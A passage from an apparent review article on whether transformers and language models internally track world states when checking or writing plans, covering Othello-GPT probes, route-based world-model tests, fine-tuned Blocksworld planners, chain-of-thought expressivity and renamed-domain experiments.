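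A replaced value also continued to influence the answer, though less than a current one. Dokme and Heck blocked attention to the place where the user first stated a value and measured how far the model's preference for that value fell. On average it fell by 14.7 log-probability units when the value was still current and by 6.3 when the user had since replaced it. Four turns after the change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one. The STRIPS Transformer, by contrast, gives an outdated write no weight.

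## Does a model that produces valid plans represent the states they pass through?

The models in the previous section read descriptions of changes. A model that writes its own plan receives a starting state and a goal, and after that its only record of how the world has changed is the list of actions it has produced. If those actions are all applicable, the model may be tracking the state, or it may only have learned which actions usually follow which. Researchers first tried to distinguish these possibilities in board games, where a transcript of legal moves resembles a valid plan.

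### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts contained only the names of the squares played. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

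In planning terms, Othello is harder than STRIPS. "This square is occupied" behaves like an atom in a delete-free domain, since no move empties a square. But the discs a move flips depend on the board at that moment, so moves have conditional effects, and a network can't find a disc's colour just by looking up the last move played on its square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error rate on an untrained network. Two-layer probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network's best layer, but about 25% of the time on the untrained network. That high error rate suggests that the two-layer probes couldn't work out the board from the moves by themselves.

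Linear probes failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse itself after every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. The network also represents which squares are occupied after only the attention heads of its first layer, as expected given that an occupied square stays occupied.

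Othello-GPT also uses this board to predict moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same result more simply, by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. *From Tokens to States* (2026) still treats Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration of a world model inside a language model.

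### Many local rules

A network can represent the board correctly even if it relies on rules that are sometimes wrong. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on reverse-engineering the network, argues that OthelloGPT computes the board by combining many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of it. One rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. The network then shifts its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error.

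The same report found 610 neurons that respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. It used the F1 score to measure how well a neuron detects its patterns. The score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases detected), and a perfect detector scores 1. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of them with an F1 score above 0.99.

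The network can also find legal moves without first computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it sometimes computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods.

How much this counts against a world model is debatable. A commenter on the heuristics report pointed out that any program for checking legal moves becomes many local checks when it runs in parallel. Another noted that a transformer can't use its finished board from one move to compute the next board in the same layer, so it has to work with partial results. The STRIPS Transformer is an extreme case, since it consists entirely of local checks, one per atom, and classifies every trace correctly. Local rules are a problem only if they are unreliable,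 as the A4 rule is. A network that relies on many unreliable rules could fail on combinations of discs that were rare in training.

### Do two routes to one state have the same future?

Legal next actions are weak evidence about the state because different states often allow the same actions. For example, one tower might have blocks A, B, C, D from top to bottom and another A, B, D, C. In both states, the only legal action is to unstack A from B, and the hand can then either put A down or stack it back on B. The legal actions don't differ until the third step, when, with A on the table, the hand can unstack B from C in the first tower and from D in the second.

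In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) base two tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two distinct states of a minimal automaton, some sequence of actions is legal from one and not from the other. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows continuations that are legal from only one of those states. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability of more than 1%.

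Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". The researchers trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
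|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The legality test and the probe suggest that all three models have learned the map, but the other columns show large differences between them. The detour test replaces some of a model's turns with other legal turns and has the model continue from there. The models trained on shortest routes hardly ever recovered, even though they produced valid routes at least 96% of the time without detours.

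The random-walk model was trained on 91 million sequences, compared with 2.9 million and 31 million for the others, so the type of route may not be the only reason for its success. Its size probably doesn't explain its success, because the model trained with altered street lengths was just as large.

A low compression score can also understate what a model has learned. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one sequence, and the model failed if it rejected a single step of any of them after the other sequence. If these continuations contained 700 turns in total, a model that wrongly rejected one turn in a thousand would fail about half the time. However, the errors don't look like isolated slips. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Routes from the true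 map, with random errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

The researchers also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% on compression and 100% on distinction recall, and it kept producing legal games when they replaced many of its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when they replaced one move in ten with a random legal move. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is therefore strongest for the version trained on random play. Models trained on expert play, as most planning models are, might represent much less of the state.

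### What carries over to a new task

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model relies on the state when it learns something new. The researchers gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on a small sample of games, each labelled by the board it led to. They repeated this with many random labellings. If a model organises games by their boards, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards.

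On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no information, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without any pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play legal Othello gave the model no advantage on this test. The pretrained model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Other models, fine-tuned to output the board itself, often got it wrong, but the boards they produced had the same legal moves as the correct ones.

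They found a similar gap in physics. A transformer learned to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, its predictions implied a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems.

These results are consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT. A network may use the board to find legal moves, while fine-tuning on a new task builds on whatever is easiest to read near the output, such as the legal moves. The probes' 99.6% accuracy also covers discs that have no effect on the next move, so the network seems to encode more than the legal moves. But a planner needs information that carries over to new goals. A Blocksworld model that grouped states by their applicable actions would treat the two towers above as the same state. This would cause no error at the first action, but if the goal is to clear block C,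 the plan must remove two blocks from one tower and three from the other.

### A language model fine-tuned on plans

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, applied both approaches, probes and output tests, to classical planning. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, on two domains. One was Blocksworld with three to five blocks. The other was a simplified Logistics domain, where a single airplane carries three or four packages between two cities. Each training example contained a goal, a starting state and a list of valid actions, without the states in between. The plans came from one of three sources:

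- Random walks choose valid actions at random for two to five steps, and the state they reach becomes the goal.
- Cycle-free walks also choose at random, but never return to a state they have already visited.
- Fast Downward, a standard planner, produces optimal or nearly optimal plans.

All the models learned to plan at these sizes. On 166 new problems per domain, they reached the goal 97% to 100% of the time on average.

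To find out what the models represent partway through a plan, the researchers cut each valid plan off at a random step and extended it with each possible next action separately, whether or not that action was applicable. For each extended plan, they recorded the model's activations at the new action and the probability it assigned to that action's tokens.

A linear probe could predict from the activations whether the new action was applicable. Its F1 score was close to 1.0 from the middle layers upward for all three kinds of training data. Often more than 90% of the actions were inapplicable, so a probe that always answered "inapplicable" would have had high accuracy but an F1 score of zero.

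This result is harder to dismiss than a successful probe for a single atom. As explained earlier, a linear function of the starting state and the actions can recover any atom in Blocksworld, so a probe for an atom might succeed without help from the network. Applicability can't be recovered this way. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on B. "Pick-up A" is applicable and "pick-up B" isn't. If C is on A instead, the reverse is true. A linear probe that reads only the state and the name of the action adds up separate contributions from each, so moving C would raise or lower both actions' scores by the same amount, when one score needs to rise and the other to fall. The network must therefore have combined the action with the state before the probe reads its activations.

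The probe doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the network to do this. The main experiments compare the fine-tuned models with each other. Probing the original Gemma would show how much of the ability was there before fine-tuning. The researchers also analysed only plans that were valid up to the cutoff, so the results give little evidence about what happens inside a model after it makes a mistake.

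### Why do the probes find some atoms and miss others?

Emami and colleagues trained probes on the random-walk models to read each atom's truth value after the new action, with mixed results. In Blocksworld, the probe for "the hand is empty" was almost perfect, while those for "x is on y" did poorly. In Logistics, the probes for package locations scored lowest. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models have only partly recovered the planning domain.

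The best and worst of these scores both have simpler explanations. The name of a valid action shows whether the hand is empty afterwards. The probe uses activations from that action's tokens, so it can predict this without a representation of the state.

The low scores for "x is on y" partly reflect how rarely these atoms are true, as Emami and colleagues suggest. With five blocks there are 20 such atoms, of which at most four can be true at once. A probe that detects 95% of true cases and wrongly reports 5% of false ones has an F1 score of 0.95 if the atom is true half the time. If the atom is true 10% of the time, about a third of the probe's detections are wrong and the score falls to 0.79, even though its error rates on true and false cases are unchanged. The probes may also have had too little training data. If each had one example per test problem, as the description of the data implies,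 it learned from about 130 examples, of which perhaps a dozen were positive.

The success of the applicability probe also suggests that the model has more of this information than the atom probes found. "Unstack A from B" is applicable only if A is on B, so to distinguish it from "unstack A from C", the model must have access to what A is on. It may hold this information at another position in the text or combine it with the action without storing it as a separate fact.

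### The whole state, or only what the goal needs

A planning model may also leave out facts that don't affect its next decisions. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, tested this with state abstraction, a theory from reinforcement learning about which states an agent can treat as the same. An abstraction is a function φ that puts states into groups. The theory distinguishes several levels:

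- A *world-irrelevant* abstraction keeps everything needed to predict future states and rewards. It may drop details that actions never affect, such as the names of containers.
- A *Q\*-irrelevant* abstraction keeps only the value of each action for reaching the goal: if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a.
- A *π\*-irrelevant* abstraction keeps only the best action: if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the same action is optimal in both states.

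A STRIPS transition model needs the first level. The other two levels are goal-oriented, and an agent that used only them could choose good actions without being able to predict future states of the world.

In their task, an agent moves along a row of containers and rearranges objects until the contents match a target. The researchers fine-tuned several language models on this task and trained two-layer probes at the position where the model chooses its next action. These are the scores for Llama-2-13B, scaled so that random guessing gets 0% and a perfect probe gets 100%:

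| What the probe had to find | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object to handle | 18% | 92% |
| Which object to handle next | 12% | 80% |
| Objects in the container next to the agent | 44% | 91% |
| The agent's location | 17% | 98% |
| Current contents of every container | 4% | 8% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the scores for facts that help choose the next action, but hardly changed the scores for the contents of all the containers, which a model needs to predict later states. The fine-tuned model reached the target 88% of the time and followed the rules in 97% of its predictions, so it could perform well without representing the complete state at that position.

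The network does hold the full state, however. At the words that name the objects, the probes recovered the containers' current contents with a score of 96%. The model seems to keep this information where the text mentions each object, and to bring forward only what it needs for the next action. Models on the boxes task also look up facts late instead of maintaining a complete list. The negative result is therefore evidence against a full state at one particular position, which is a weaker conclusion than the model having no world model.

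Li, Cao and Cheung use their distinction to question the Othello results. They argue that one can work out most of an Othello board from its legal moves, so a successful probe can't show whether the network represents the board itself or only what it needs for its task. The fine-tuning results of Vafa and colleagues weaken this argument somewhat, because they include many wrong boards with exactly the right legal moves. But the general point also applies to Blocksworld, where a probe is more informative if it tests facts that the next action doesn't depend on, such as the order of blocks deep inside a tower.

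Leaving out irrelevant facts can also be good design. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that reduce an agent's observations to a few fields, such as its location, inventory and the places it has searched. Such a summary helps with the task it was made for, but may omit facts needed for a different goal.

### What the models consider likely

Emami and colleagues also tested whether the models give valid actions higher probabilities than invalid ones. They ranked all possible next actions by the average log probability of their tokens. A model passed a test plan only if every valid action ranked above every invalid one. The table below gives the share of test plans each model passed. "With states" refers to models that also learned to write out the state after every action.

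| Domain | Random walks | Cycle-free walks | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| Blocksworld, with states | 83% | 20% | 19% |
| Logistics | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Logistics, with states | 79% | 27% | 4% |
| Average | 81% | 29% | 9% |

The models trained on the planner's output mostly failed this test, even though a probe could read from their activations which actions were valid. This can happen because a planner's output never includes valid but pointless actions, so training teaches the model to give them almost no probability, just as it does for impossible ones. Emami and colleagues found that the model gave negligible probability to every action, valid or invalid, except the one it was about to choose. An action's probability depends on both whether it is possible and whether it is a good idea, and this test can't separate the two.

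Cycle-free walks have the same problem in a milder form. In both domains, it is always valid to undo the last action, for example by putting down a block that was just picked up. But this returns to an earlier state, so it never occurs in a cycle-free walk. A model that imitated these walks perfectly would give the undoing action zero probability, so it could not reliably rank that action above invalid ones. The researchers also suspect that the missing cycles explain the gap between the two kinds of walk.

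High scores for the random-walk models are more informative, because their training data contains all kinds of valid actions and no invalid ones. To pass, a model must completely separate valid actions from invalid ones, and these models did so on about four plans in five. They have apparently learned which actions are possible and use this to determine what they write.

### More blocks than in training

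A model that applies general rules should still work on problems with more blocks. Emami and colleagues tested the Blocksworld models on 261 problems with 6 to 10 blocks. In this table, a plan counts as valid if every action is applicable, even if the plan doesn't reach the goal.

| Blocks | Random walks: goal reached / valid | Cycle-free walks: goal reached / valid | Planner: goal reached / valid |
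|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% / 72% | 53% / 53% | 59% / 64% |
| 7 | 0% / 60% | 28% / 30% | 31% / 40% |
| 8 | 0% / 55% | 6% / 14% | 14% / 23% |
| 9 | 0% / 51% | 2% / 16% | 6% / 16% |
| 10 | 0% / 58% | 0% / 4% | 6% / 10% |

The random-walk models, which had done best on the probability test, didn't reach any goals, though more than half of their plans contained only applicable actions. Their training plans had at most five actions, and moving one block usually takes two, so the plans included few large rearrangements. Cycle-free walks get further from the starting state in the same number of steps, which may be why the models trained on them did better.

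On these larger problems, the random-walk models could also no longer separate valid from invalid actions by probability. The linear probes for applicability still worked well for all three kinds of training data. This suggests that the part of the network that compares actions with the state generalises better than the part that selects the output. The applicability probe's scores are also a poor predictor of planning success, since they stayed high even where no plan reached the goal.

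Training the models to write out every intermediate state didn't clearly help. It didn't significantly change the results of the applicability probes or consistently affect those of the probability test. In Logistics, the random-walk and cycle-free models trained to write states reached the goal only 5% and 2% of the time. Writing states makes the training sequences much longer, and training on additional plans raised the average success rate to 97%, so the initial failures probably reflect too little training. The researchers left the models that write states out of the test with more blocks because their plans would have been about two and a half times as long as those in training.

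### Does the planner use what the probe finds?

Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the information the probes found. This matters because the activations of the models trained on a planner's output separate valid from invalid actions, but their probabilities don't. The models also performed poorly on larger problems, where good performance would have been indirect evidence that a model uses its representation.

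The Othello experiments show that a model can use such a representation, and the same kind of edit would test whether a planner does. Suppose a researcher makes a random-walk model represent "B is clear" as true while another block is still on B. If the network uses a stored record of that atom, stacking a block on B and picking up B should each become more likely in states where their other preconditions hold, while the probabilities of actions that don't involve B should hardly change. If the edit affected only one of those two actions, the network would more likely be judging each action separately, without a shared record of the state.

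## What changes when a model writes out its reasoning?

Most of the models discussed so far had to work out the current state in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text before its answer, can record the state in that text instead. Once it has written the state after action 16, it only has to apply action 17 to get the next one, so it can check a plan of 100 actions as 100 small problems.

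### One transition at a time

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power this adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens after an input of length n. Their main theorem is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve within that many steps or that much memory, up to a constant factor. A transformer can therefore carry out at least one step of computation per written token. It can't solve anything that a machine with room to store the text and a little working memory couldn't solve. The consequences depend on how much the model writes:

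| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| about n | at least every regular language |
| any polynomial in n | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The third row includes Lights Out and the balls under cups, a problem that probably no fixed-depth transformer can solve if it answers immediately. In the proof, the transformer writes one state per action. For five cups there are 120 arrangements, each with its own token. At each step, the latest token represents the previous arrangement, an attention head fetches the next swap from the input, and a feed-forward layer looks up the new arrangement.

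Using one token per state is impractical for Lights Out, where 25 lamps have over 33 million states. In the proof for Turing machines, the transformer instead writes only what changes at each step, and attention finds the latest change to the memory cell it needs, as in the last-write lookup for STRIPS atoms. In Lights Out, a model could write "lamp 7 off" after a press, which would record the result of a conditional effect as an ordinary write. In plain STRIPS, the name of each action already determines what it writes, so for a fixed domain, writing out states does not expand what a hard-attention transformer can express, though it may make a procedure easier to learn.

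With text of polynomial length, a transformer can solve only problems in P, so it can't decide whether a plan exists for every STRIPS problem unless P equals PSPACE. With no limit on the text, it can simulate any Turing machine, as the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. But like the earlier constructions, these proofs use hand-built weights and idealised attention. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their proofs don't show that a transformer can learn to use the intermediate steps.

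### Why longer inputs are still hard

After writing 16 arrangements in the cups procedure, the transformer has to find the 17th swap in the input, and a network trained on short inputs may not have learned to do this at greater distances. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues analyse this problem in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, using the counting language C-RASP[Pos] and the idealised learner described earlier. They prove that if a C-RASP[Pos] program can decide a problem by writing a chain of thought from a fixed set of tokens, the problem is in TC⁰. So a transformer with a chain of thought can express the cups problem, but the guarantee of generalising to longer inputs probably doesn't cover that problem.

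Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to two operations, copying from arbitrary positions and finding the latest of several values. As a remedy for copying, the input gives each position a unique label, called a signpost, which the model repeats when it refers to that position. For finding the latest value, the model logs only actual changes, in the form "lamp 7: on → off". It can then recover the current value by counting, as in well-formed planning domains. With both remedies and a supply of signposts that grows with the input, they prove that the idealised learner can generalise on any problem a Turing machine can solve.

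The experiments used six-layer transformers trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols. For PARITY, the successful format alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. The last token is the answer. The model only has to compare two counts, rather than find a particular bit. This format worked at twice the training length, where an ordinary chain of thought failed. For permutations of five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log improved it further. These figures come from the three best runs for each format, so they show what training can achieve more than what it usually achieves.

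A model that writes its own plan has an easier task than one checking someone else's. If it writes the state after each action, each new action comes right after the previous state. If the set of objects is fixed and the atoms are always listed in the same order, each atom's previous value is a fixed number of tokens back. Writing states doesn't guarantee better results, and the planners that Emami and colleagues trained to do it gained no clear advantage.

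### A lookup table in the neurons

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied what a network does between one written state and the next. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on three tasks, each with 60 states. The model reads a sequence of actions and then writes the state after each one. The easiest task is addition modulo 60. The second is harder because the order of the actions matters, but it is still in TC⁰. The hardest is tracking the even rearrangements of five objects, which is as hard as the cups problem.

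Activation patching on the hardest task suggested that the feed-forward layers mainly determine the next state. Some attention heads bring the current action to the position of the last written state, and feed-forward neurons in the last few layers then raise the score of the correct next state. The final layer accounted for 72% of that increase. The task has 60 actions and 60 states, which make 3,600 possible pairs, and each state results from exactly 60 of them. In the final layer, 90% of the neurons responded mostly to pairs that lead to one particular next state. About 15% responded to all 60 pairs for their state and to no others.

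Different state-action pairs that lead to the same next state activated almost the same neurons, while pairs that lead to different states activated almost entirely different ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has recovered the automaton. This is a narrower achievement than passing the tests that Vafa and colleagues applied to models of Manhattan and Othello, which required the network to recognise by itself that two long routes lead to the same place. In Zhang's setting, two histories that reach the same state are already written as the same token, so the network only has to combine that token with one action.

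In this form, the mechanism also wouldn't scale to planning. Eight blocks can form 394,353 arrangements on the table, far too many for each to have its own set of neurons. A network that had learned the STRIPS rules would need to check only the few atoms that an action involves.

The model depends on the last state it wrote. When the researchers replaced that state with a false one, the model predicted the correct next state only 1.7% of the time, whereas errors in earlier states made almost no difference. In these tasks a mistake makes every later state wrong, because an action never leads from two different states to the same one. In STRIPS, a later action can correct the mistake. If a model wrongly writes that the hand is empty, the next action that really empties it makes the record correct again.

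Training on sequences that contained false states raised the network's accuracy after a false state from 1.7% to 89.6%. Probes could still recover the true previous state from this network's activations, and the researchers suggest that it retrieves the state from its earlier computations instead of from the text. After such training, a model may therefore not rely only on the states it writes.

A version trained on sequences of up to 20 actions still did worse on longer ones. It got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at 23 and none at 30. A recurrent network made no errors at any of these lengths. The table of transitions is the same at every length, so the model probably fails because it has trouble finding the right action in a longer input, a difficulty that Kraus and colleagues describe.

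### Blocksworld with the names changed

The networks in that study learned their transition rules during training. A language model that receives a planning problem in its prompt may have to learn the rules from the prompt itself, and ordinary Blocksworld is a poor test of this because models have read so much about stacking blocks. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, therefore includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the STRIPS rules but replaces the names with unrelated words:

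| Ordinary name | Mystery name |
|---|---|
| pick up x | attack x |
| put down x | succumb x |
| stack x on y | overcome x from y |
| unstack x from y | feast x from y |
| x is clear | province x |
| x is on the table | planet x |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand holds x | pain x |
| x is on y | x craves y |

"Attack x" requires province x, planet x and harmony, then deletes all three and adds pain x. A conventional planner would treat the original and renamed versions identically. Researchers still use such tests. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, replaces the names with labels such as "pred7" and "act3".

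Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, used it to study QwQ-32B, an open model that its developers trained to write long chains of thought. They gave it 300 puzzles with four blocks, each in ordinary words and in 15 sets of replacement names. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% with the names above. Its reasoning also became much longer, at about 16,000 tokens on average instead of 3,600. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without this training, fell from 38% to zero. (Much stronger models now exist, and the next section covers their planning scores.)

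Some of the drop may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the names. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences about a hand and blocks, while the mystery prompt lists the facts that each action needs, adds and deletes. Testing an ordinary puzzle written in the mystery prompt's format would separate the two effects.

Accuracy also ranged from 5% to 48% across sets of names, excluding a set of random strings. It was 65% with the random strings, because the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, probably from its training data. The researchers suggest that when names have a coherent meaning, the model has more difficulty setting it aside. The 5% accuracy with the gardening words "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune" fits this explanation, but accuracy with a set of cooking words was 27%, close to the 29% with nonsense words such as "flixate".

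### Different names, similar activations

The word "attack" stands for picking up in one set of action names, and "illuminate" does in another. If the model learns what "attack" stands for, its activations at that word should come to resemble those at "illuminate". To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the activations at each action's name at successive points in the reasoning. They then subtracted the average over all four actions, leaving what distinguishes each action from the others.

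The resulting vectors for the same action grew more similar across sets of names until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, when their similarity levelled off. At roughly the same point, the model moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. By layer 40, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each of the four actions, whatever its name.

The researchers also found that vectors for different actions became less similar over time, and concluded that the model actively distinguishes between them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting the average makes the four vectors add up to zero, so when "attack" moves closer to the shared vector for picking up, it must on the whole move away from the other three.

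The original base model, without the reasoning training, shows nearly the same convergence when it reads the text that QwQ-32B wrote, so it could already adapt the meaning of a word to its context. The researchers conclude that reasoning training mainly teaches a model to write the long text in which this happens. But the activations might converge only because they reflect the surrounding words. Later in the text, "attack" appears in the same kinds of sentences and at the same points in plans as "illuminate" does in the version that uses that word.

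### Do the refined representations help?

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Kharlapenko and colleagues took them from late in the reasoning on 40 solved puzzles and injected them early in the reasoning on 100 new ones. At each action or predicate name between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activation h with two parts h and one part refined vector, rescaled to the length of h. With the names in the table above, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%.

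That increase is the best result from four layers, for the set of names that responded most. The average over 14 sets of names was far smaller:

| Layer | Vectors from the same names | Vectors averaged over all names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 points | +1.8 points |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Both results at layer 20 and the second one at layer 40 are statistically significant on a one-sided test, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons. Random vectors helped in the early layers, perhaps because they disrupted the words' usual meanings, but they didn't help at layer 20.

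A stricter control gives each action the refined vector of a different action, so that "attack" might receive the vector for stacking. This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry the action's role. But from layer 30 onwards, the mismatched vectors helped about as much as the correct ones, so any benefit there can't come from information about which action is which.

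Two further experiments used mismatched vectors as the baseline from the start. Subtracting an action's own refined vector reduced accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting a mismatched one, with a standard error of about one point. Replacing the activations at the names with the shared vectors also worked better when each vector matched its action. These effects are small, but they are better evidence than the rise from 33% to 43%. In the replacement experiment, the model kept reasonable accuracy even when every action received the same vector, so it must be able to get much of the information it needs from elsewhere in the text.

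Models can also form such representations without being able to use them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) showed four open models a random walk over a grid of unrelated words. The activations for the words came to mirror the grid's layout. But when the models had to infer a rule such as "answer with the word two steps down" from examples, they reached at most about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle.

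### From the state to the precondition

The study of QwQ-32B gives some evidence that a model can learn in context which role an action plays, but it doesn't show whether the refined vector for "attack" contains the action's preconditions. All 15 versions have the same rules, so the shared vector could encode anything that picking up has in common across them, such as the fact that a stacking action usually follows. A more informative test would change a rule while keeping the names. If "attack" no longer needed harmony (an empty hand), a vector that encodes preconditions should change, and injecting the changed vector should make the model accept an attack while the hand is full.

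*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) directly tested whether agents apply a single precondition, but did not look for where the network stores it. The agents, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, move files between folders and must never move a locked one. They are occasionally told that a file's lock has been toggled, but not whether the file is now locked, so they have to work that out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning before each command, at most 2.3% did, even when the researchers deleted the reasoning from earlier turns.

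Difficulty in tracking the locks explains few of the errors. Of the 112 violations that Qwen3-8B committed on log files without reasoning, 106 involved a file that the text had described as locked and that nobody had toggled since. The researchers also supplied a correct table of every file's status just before the command, and compared this with other kinds of text on the same 400 prompts:

| Text before the command | Share of attempts that broke the rule, Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
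|---|---|---|
| nothing | 49% | 40% |
| a row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| a correct table of the state | 32% | 16% |
| the model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Even with the correct state in context, these models could output a command whose preconditions the state did not satisfy. Reasoning helps them partly by checking the preconditions against the state, which a conventional plan checker does automatically.

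The commands also followed the reasoning when it was wrong. In 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after writing its own reasoning for the locked version. When the researchers gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 cases. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the decision to move the file in one pair. The model seems to act on the plan it has written down without rechecking it against the state recorded a few lines earlier.

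## Does knowing which actions are valid amount to planning?

A transition model specifies which actions are applicable and what state each one leads to, but not which to choose. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The trace "pick-up A, stack A on B, unstack A from B, put-down A" contains only applicable actions and ends in the state where it started. A model could repeat these four actions forever and pass every validity test without reaching the goal.

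The shortest plan is "pick-up B, stack B on C, pick-up A, stack A on B". A model that identified every applicable action but chose among them at random would produce this plan on average once in 36 attempts, because it would have three, three, two and two options at the four steps. For a tower of n blocks, the chance of producing the shortest plan is 1/(n!)², which is about one in 1.6 billion for eight blocks.

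Conventional planners use search to get from valid actions to a plan. The models that Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted from their transformers solved problems only because a planner searched with them. A network that writes plans by itself could look several steps ahead before choosing an action, or it could follow a learned rule. In Blocksworld, the rule of moving every block to the table before building requires no look-ahead. The random-walk models that Emami and colleagues trained apparently used neither method, since their plans for larger problems were often valid but never reached the goal.

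### When a program checks the actions

If a network lacked only knowledge of the rules, a program that blocked every inapplicable action would make it a planner. Fritzsche and colleagues tested this while trying to improve on PlanGPT, which fails on problems larger than those in its training data. They attribute this failure to the many equivalent descriptions of each problem, which differ only in object names or the order of atoms.

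Their remedy is symmetry-aware training. The network receives each problem twice, with different random names for the objects, and training penalises any difference in how it processes the two copies. The loss is

L = L_pred + L_att + L_hid,

where L_pred is the usual prediction error, L_att sums the squared differences between the attention scores of the two copies, and L_hid does the same for part of each activation vector. Fritzsche and colleagues also turned each atom into a single vector and removed the position encodings, so the order of the atoms can't affect the result.

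They then generated plans in three ways: with the network alone, with a program that blocked all inapplicable actions, and with a program that also applied each action and gave the network the resulting state as a new problem. The table shows the share of problems solved by PlanGPT and by their own plan generator, SymTED.

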